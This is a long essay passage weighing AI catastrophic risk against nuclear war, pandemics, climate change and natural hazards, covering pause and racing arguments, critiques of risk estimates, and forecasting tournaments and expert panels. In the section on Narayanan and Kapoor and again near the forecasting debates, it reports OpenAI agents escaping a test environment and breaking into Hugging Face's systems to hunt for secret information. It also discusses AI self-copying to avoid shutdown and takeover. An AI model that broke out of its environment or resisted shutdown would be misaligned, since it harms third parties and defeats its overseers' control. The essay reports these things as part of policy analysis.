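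Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that racing isn't in a country's own interest. Alignment would prevent only one of the catastrophes that a race makes more likely. Others include deliberate misuse, a rival's preventive war, and nuclear instability, which could arise if AI made missile-carrying submarines easy to find. New laws and treaties take time however capable AI becomes. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if nobody is willing to stop.

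They also doubt that the winner would gain so much. A country may need a long lead to dominate others, and rivals can shorten that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. If the winner loses control of its AI, it has no advantage.

They express the argument in payoffs, which show one country's ranking of the outcomes. The numbers have no meaning beyond their order.

| Outcome for country A | The racers' view | With the dangers of a race added | With a smaller prize for the winner |
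|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, A does better by racing whether or not the rival races, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In the last column, A gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back, but does better by racing if the rival races, so on these numbers racing is never the worse choice.

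The case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race. If we take the numbers literally, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have a substantial effect, especially with agreements that each side can verify. They didn't believe that a true race had begun in 2025, and cited research that found little evidence that China was pursuing one. They mention but leave aside another argument for restraint. If a race is likely enough to end in extinction, "both race" is worse than letting the rival win, and A should hold back regardless.

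### Ways a pause could backfire

The simplest objection to waiting is that the work would move elsewhere. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without restraining others, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement, backed by controls on the few companies that make advanced chips and the machinery to produce them. This answers the objection well, but it means a pause by one country would achieve little unless others followed.

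A government might also sign the agreement and continue AI development in secret, perhaps inside a military programme. Large projects are hard to hide because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed. If that happened, a halt could give superintelligence to the least scrupulous government.

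If factories keep making chips during a pause, AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, even if everyone has obeyed it. Whoever resumes first can train a far larger model than any before it. The draft agreement requires chips to be tracked and kept at monitored sites but not destroyed, so a country that broke it could move quickly. Scher and colleagues say that if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, such a country might need a decade or more, but they chose the milder course so that people could go on using AI.

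Countries sometimes break arms treaties or stay outside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew and built a bomb. That is a respectable record for half a century of nuclear weapons, but a single exception could be fatal with superintelligence. The draft therefore requires a country that withdraws to give up its large chip clusters and lets the others attack if it resumes dangerous work. The threat might deter cheating, but it could also start a war, and anyone arguing for a halt has to count that risk against it. Discussing a similar scheme, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was inside.

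Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. The agencies that enforce it would have a reason to keep it going, and some expert will always doubt that superintelligence is safe. The draft makes this more likely by giving both the United States and China a veto over relaxing the pause. A permanent halt would also defeat the asymmetry argument, which assumes that the benefits come eventually. Bostrom's 2002 paper counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in itself.

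Supporters can reply that both governments would want the wealth and cures that safe superintelligence could bring, and that the draft requires a review every three years. They can add that ending a pause is easier than undoing extinction. These replies are reasonable, but a review that either side can block is a weak guarantee that the halt would end. A treaty would be easier to defend if it set out in advance which tests would end the halt and who would judge them.

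## The view that comparisons of AI with other risks are unreliable

Ord's ranking, Bostrom's break-even calculations and the case for a treaty all depend on some estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Other researchers think nobody can produce an estimate good enough to guide policy. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who object mainly to the estimates themselves. The risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that wars, epidemics and failing institutions make one another worse, so a list of separate dangers can mislead even if every number on it is right.

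### Why the numbers lack support

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this, and although their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include, that is accurate enough to set a price. For AI, people have suggested extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

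Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can estimate the frequency of huge ones that nobody has seen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

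Forecasters are left to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts spent months debating superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in short-range forecasting, with each group trying to persuade the other. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Public figures' estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

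Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, it takes around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better, using a standard scoring rule. The flaw affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes the score even then, so its effect is hard to distinguish from luck.

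Anyone can check the rare events separately, so the problem is smaller than this suggests. Take 3,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 1%. The second forecaster's figures imply that 30 will happen, but only about 15 will, which is hard to explain by luck. Much rarer events are still hard to check, since telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million takes tens of thousands of questions. And forecasting elections or wars well wouldn't show that someone can forecast the effects of superintelligence.

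Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A private company may act on a hunch, but they think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials forbid developers to release models openly, they owe the people who lose out an explanation based on more than a forecaster's intuition. Precise-looking numbers may not help officials think clearly, either. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

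### Different kinds of uncertainty

Even two well-founded probabilities may not be comparable. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course to hit was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects decisions that leaders haven't made yet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use this contrast to define a speculative risk as one whose true size might turn out to be zero. They consider a catastrophe caused by unaligned AI speculative, like the YR4 risk, and want research to find out whether the danger is real.

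The comparison with YR4 is less reassuring than it sounds. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's orbit, and their measurements didn't affect it. Companies keep making AI systems more powerful while researchers study them, and an experiment that proved the danger might also cause the disaster.

A reader of the 2024 essay raised the further problem that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent because companies have to make their models controllable to sell them. One person might therefore estimate a 10% risk assuming a lot of safety work, while another gives the same figure assuming very little, and the two estimates wouldn't measure the same thing even if they appeared in the same ranking.

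### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor instead reason from how earlier technologies spread. Electricity took nearly 40 years after the first electric power station opened to raise productivity much, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to change society about as slowly, with people remaining in control. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a rebuttal, questions this choice of reference class. The challenge is fair, because someone who says that AI extinction has no useful precedent can't rely heavily on electricity as a precedent either.

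The policy they recommend is resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They list measures that would help whichever view of AI is correct:

- protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy
- hiring technical experts into government and making developers disclose more
- building early-warning systems and protecting whistleblowers
- helping defenders, such as software companies, to use AI

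The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report for policymakers, also treats acting under uncertainty as unavoidable and describes three views of where AI is heading.

Other measures are disputed, including releasing models openly, encouraging competition and having many regulators instead of one. These would prevent a few companies or officials from gaining too much power, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend proceeding cautiously with openness and competition. Their position is reasonable if superintelligence is very unlikely, but holding it requires judging how unlikely superintelligence is.

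### How they responded to the advances of 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs, but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such rules would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather put the effort into defence. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

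They concede more than they did in 2025. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because even if a defence would work better than restrictions, that doesn't help much if the government can't organise one.

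Their position on self-improving AI has softened too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. A month later, they published an essay reporting evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. They include the essay in *At a glance*, a list of their main work.

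An incident that July is harder to fit into their framework. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for secret information to use in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks come from deploying AI, not developing it, and that systems which pursue a goal too literally would fail early tests and never get important jobs. These agents failed a test, but they harmed another company in the process.

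### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer and Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, argued in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk had ignored much of what disaster researchers know. Disaster researchers assess a risk by looking at the hazard, such as an earthquake, and at who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well they can respond. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed around 500 in Chile. Ranking the two by magnitude would put the less deadly one first. Chile's death toll was lower partly because the earthquake struck offshore, but the country's strict building codes also saved many lives.

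Lists of existential risks tend to rank hazards this way, with rows for nuclear war and pandemics but none for fragile food supplies or distrusted governments. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field took its values from a small group who prize a vast, technologically advanced future and don't represent the people whose lives are at stake.

They worry that those values could lead to harmful policies, because almost any precaution can seem worthwhile if an astronomically large future is at stake. They point to Bostrom's work on the "vulnerable world", which considers surveillance of everyone on Earth as a way to stop individuals from destroying civilization with an easily made weapon. Bostrom explored this idea without calling for it to be adopted immediately. But a government could use his argument to justify such surveillance, which could also keep a tyranny in power permanently, an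 existential catastrophe on the broad definition. The draft treaty adds to this worry because it allows military strikes.

Cremer and Kemp want more varied methods and more public say over which risks to run. Their point about vulnerability is useful for war and disease, where stored food and trusted officials save lives whatever the cause. It is less useful against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for a way around each defence. Someone who thinks such a superintelligence is the main danger could accept their account of earthquakes and still put AI first.

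### Slow damage and double counting

AI could also make societies more vulnerable to other shocks. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risk, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up. Manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption might gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow harm, but they blame ordinary commercial incentives more than attackers and doubt that the result would be existential.

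Accumulative risk is difficult to put in a table with one row for each hazard. Suppose that over the next 50 years there is a 20% chance of a great war, a 20% chance of a terrible pandemic, a 50% chance that AI badly weakens institutions, and a 2% chance of an AI takeover. A society with sound institutions would have a 5% chance of failing to recover from either the war or the pandemic, and a society with weakened institutions would have a 15% chance.

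The average failure rate is 10%, halfway between 5% and 15%. War therefore contributes 20% × 10% = 2 percentage points of existential risk, and so do pandemics. Adding the takeover gives a total of about 6%. Without the weakening, war and pandemics would contribute 1 point each, so AI's indirect effect is 2 points.

| Row in the table | Everyone leaves out the indirect effect | Everyone includes it |
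|---|---|---|
| War | 1% | 2% |
| Pandemics | 1% | 2% |
| AI | 2% | 4% |
| Sum of the rows | 4% | 8% |
| Correct total | 6% | 6% |

If the specialists on war and pandemics rely on history and the AI specialist considers only takeover, their table leaves out a third of the danger. If all of them include deaths that involve AI together with war or a pandemic, they count 2 points twice. An editor could correct the total by assigning those 2 points to a single row, but the choice of row would be arbitrary and would change the ranking.

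Comparing how much each possible measure would reduce the total is better than comparing hazards, though it still requires numbers. In this example, keeping institutions strong would cut the total from 6% to 4%. Preventing every takeover would do the same, as would preventing every great war. But institutions have no row in the table, so someone using it to divide a budget might give them nothing.

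### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that attention to extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects that technology leaders have a motive for warning about extinction, since they present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That may be true of some of them, but it wouldn't explain why researchers resign from AI companies to issue the same warnings, as Jacob Coxon did.

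The best direct evidence goes against the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

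This result makes sense because public concern isn't a fixed quantity. Legislators' time and research budgets are more limited, and the experiments didn't measure either. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that rules for a few leading AI companies may be necessary but would leave older problems such as surveillance and market concentration untouched. They want one agency to deal with all of these. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after hundreds of researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the warning evidently didn't stop lawmakers from working on AI. Nobody knows whether they would have done more about present harms without the warning.

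### Choosing without a reliable estimate

A donor who refuses to compare AI with pandemics still has to decide where to give, and splitting the money equally is as much a judgement as Ord's table. Officials who reject a $1 billion precaution against a $1 trillion disaster because of its cost are likewise acting as if it would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. A reader raised a related point with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if the uncertainty is so deep.

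Their main defence is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a moral principle, and it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. It can also place the burden on a company that releases a dangerous model, because the release exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they too could ask for a justification.

Other catastrophic risks also lack reliable estimates. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they are much less sure how many people would survive the years of reduced sunlight that followed. Estimates for nuclear war can't draw on any past war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Governments still search for asteroids and negotiate arms treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that telescopes and hotlines are worth having whether the risk is large or small, and they would be largely right.

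The quality of an estimate matters most when a decision depends on it. Laboratories should screen orders for synthetic DNA whether AI adds a lot to the danger of an engineered pandemic or nothing. Ord's ranking is more fragile, because the 2022 tournament forecasts differed by at least as much as his hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody should treat the order of such a list as established. But a regulator deciding whether to let a company release an extremely capable model needs some view of how large the risk is, because the right decision depends on it. If the regulator states that view as a range and gives reasons for it, other people can at least find the mistakes.

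## How large AI risk is beside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural hazards

Despite Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, researchers still ask people how likely AI and other dangers are to cause a catastrophe. Most of the large comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. In these comparisons, the ranking of dangers depends heavily on who answers and on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

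### The 2026 expert panel

The institute's newest comparison draws on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Narayanan, a co-author of that paper, objects to basing policy on estimates of extinction but not to forecasting AI.

For the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also questioned superforecasters and members of the public. One pair of questions concerned a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. Forecasters estimated the chance of such an event from any source and the chance of one related to AI. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one,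 it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

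The slow scenario already looks too slow, because today's AI agents can do more than assist. The rapid scenario is demanding, because it requires machines to match skilled people at physical work within four years. The most likely outcome may fall between the two.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Dividing the 2% AI-related risk under slow progress by 30% suggests a total risk of about 7%, compared with the 15% that experts gave for rapid progress. Subtracting the AI-related part leaves roughly 5 percentage points in each case, so the panel doesn't seem to expect faster AI progress to change the other risks much. This inference is rough, because medians don't have to add up. The panel's members are also AI specialists, so they estimate the risks of war and disease as well-informed outsiders.

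Superforecasters put the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, at 70%. Experts put it at 62%, and the public's median was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. So superforecasters are not generally reluctant to believe that AI will do harm. In earlier studies, they disagreed with the experts about whether it would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone.

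### The tournament of 2022

The tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite was the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, wrote their arguments and tried to change one another's minds. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute also asked participants to predict the other participants' forecasts and rewarded those who did this best. It calls this method reciprocal scoring.

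The table shows the median chances by 2100. The threshold for a catastrophe is again the death of 10% of humanity, and extinction means a population below 5,000. In the rows for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, "experts" are specialists in that danger.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
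| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | – | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction, because they expected most nuclear wars to leave many survivors. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe of that kind would kill nearly everyone. For superforecasters, this is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and under 1% for pathogens. For the experts, it is 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons. A government could use the superforecasters' figures to put nuclear war first if it mainly fears losing hundreds of millions of people, or AI first if it mainly fears extinction.

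The experts' columns are less useful for ranking the risks, because different people filled in each row. About 30 AI experts answered for AI, 13 nuclear experts for nuclear weapons and only seven specialists for pathogens. Williams, who wrote up the pandemic results with the institute, reports that every group thought pathogens were the least likely of the three man-made dangers to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Yet the seven specialists gave pathogens a higher chance of causing extinction than the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. People may also rate their own subject as especially dangerous. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, while experts in other fields put it at 0.19%. But both groups put the chance of a catastrophe at 8%, so specialists don't always give higher estimates for their own subject.

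The experts weren't typical of their professions either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. The 12% for AI therefore comes from a small and probably worried group, though it is close to the 10% that the larger 2026 panel gave for rapid progress.

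### How forecasters reached their figures for war and disease

Forecasters can learn little from history about the risk of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that most of them started from a base rate of zero, because no use of nuclear weapons has killed a tenth of humanity. Some then applied the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in n years is unlikely to have a yearly probability above 3/n. For 77 years of nuclear weapons, that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year, which would compound to about 95% by 2100, so the record rules out very little. Other forecasters counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, but one team called such adjustments "very subjective".

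The main dispute was about nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophe. Others doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter. This disagreement probably explains why nuclear experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two on catastrophe but a factor of seven on extinction. Those who thought extinction unlikely also pointed out that the bombs would mostly fall on the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic.

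Natural pandemics have a longer record. Most teams estimated that a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries, a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 would be 20–24%. The median forecasts were lower because forecasters expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep improving, though they also counted climate change, air travel and ageing populations as factors that raise the risk. Many doubted that governments or terrorists would find engineered diseases useful, since a pathogen can't be aimed and may kill the attacker's own side.

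Teams discussed many questions about disease, but not how likely pathogens are to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The institute kept those two questions out of the main tournament because its funders worried that discussing them might produce dangerous ideas. People answered them in separate surveys and didn't explain their answers, so the figures in the pathogen row got less scrutiny than the others.

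Some catastrophes also fit two categories. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts about the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic caused by people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The extra 1.2 percentage points could count as a risk from pathogens or from AI.

### What the accuracy check found

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the biggest surprises were about AI. Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. On three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached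 gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

The experts' correct predictions of fast change in AI don't show that they are also right about its danger, because they wrongly expected fast change in other fields too. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated by a factor of 60 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, while superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32.

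The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than the public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. So far, then, a good record on questions about the next two or three years is no reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

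The check does cast doubt on the superforecasters' timing. They gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Both figures look low at the end of 2026. But faster progress would explain only part of the two groups' disagreement about extinction risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Even when they assumed AGI would arrive, the superforecasters gave a lower risk than the experts had given without assuming it.

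However, the fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. That fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall mainly because they were good at predicting one another, which may only show that they talk to one another a lot.

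Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. In a forum discussion of the results, a member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had firm views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand, so the difference between 0.0043% and 0.012% in the extinction column deserves very little weight.

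### Why the two sides didn't converge

Few people changed their minds after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. People with strong concerns about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

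In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller group. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working out together why they disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute chose them for their strong disagreement, so their figures mark two ends of the debate and don't show how common each view is.

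The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive and the economy large would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants became less worried, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

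The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years nearly agreed, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a 50% fall in population or a severe decline in human well-being. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about timing, although these outcomes also cover more than the study's definition of an existential catastrophe.

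The participants also looked for questions that would settle part of the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was roughly the kind of demonstration they wanted, but it didn't show that an AI could avoid being shut down.

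The disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare similarly alongside something more intelligent. More discussion may not resolve this, because each group weighs new arguments by its own assumptions.

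### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The MIT survey mentioned earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher percentages. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments do nothing new. They gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information.

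The definition of "catastrophic" explains much of the difference. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's, and Covid-19 exceeded it several times over. An outcome could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud around the world might reach $100 billion without imagining any familiar kind of disaster.

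An expert can therefore give false information a 12.8% chance of causing a "catastrophe" while considering extinction almost impossible. No formula converts one estimate into the other, because the study didn't record which kind of harm each expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues say that comparing their results with the tournament's is difficult. The 24 areas of risk also can't be added up to get a total, because they overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI's help could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

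The study is more useful for comparing AI risks with one another and for judging precautions. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts, their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12% each. Their estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than most, and that each expert rated only areas in their own field.

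### Government assessments

Governments also compare AI with other dangers, but for different purposes. A RAND assessment prepared for the US government (Willis et al., 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The researchers found that the overall danger had been growing and would probably grow further over the next decade, though not because of volcanoes or asteroids. The law behind the assessment, in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and sets no minimum death toll.

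Such differences matter even for natural hazards, which are the easiest to measure. Willis and colleagues give a yearly chance of 0.0067% for a supereruption, which implies about a 0.5% chance by 2100. In the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 0.05% chance to a catastrophe from all natural hazards other than disease. Both estimates can be right if at most about one supereruption in ten would kill a tenth of humanity.

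Climate change is the hardest of these risks to compare with AI. The tournament included questions about temperature and clean energy but none about how likely climate change is to kill 10% of people or everyone. A five-year limit would suit it poorly anyway, because deaths from heat, hunger and displacement would accumulate over decades. The nearest comparable figure is Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. Climate change could also make other dangers worse, for example by helping new diseases emerge.

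Britain updates its National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment of dangers to the country, more often. It published the latest edition on 14 July 2026. The government ranks a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the most severe risks, with potentially catastrophic effects and a high likelihood, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that the government also added seven risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats, at a time when AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

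In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the previous edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency. This answer isn't evidence that officials consider an AI takeover unlikely. The register helps local authorities, businesses and emergency services with events that would affect Britain and that they can prepare for, such as a failed water supply. It also uses "catastrophic" on a national scale, and an event that killed everyone in Britain would kill less than 1% of humanity.

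### Order, size and disagreement

The most secure result is that natural hazards other than disease rank last. Superforecasters judged AI about 40 times as likely as these hazards to cause a catastrophe and nearly 90 times as likely to cause extinction, so the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the order.

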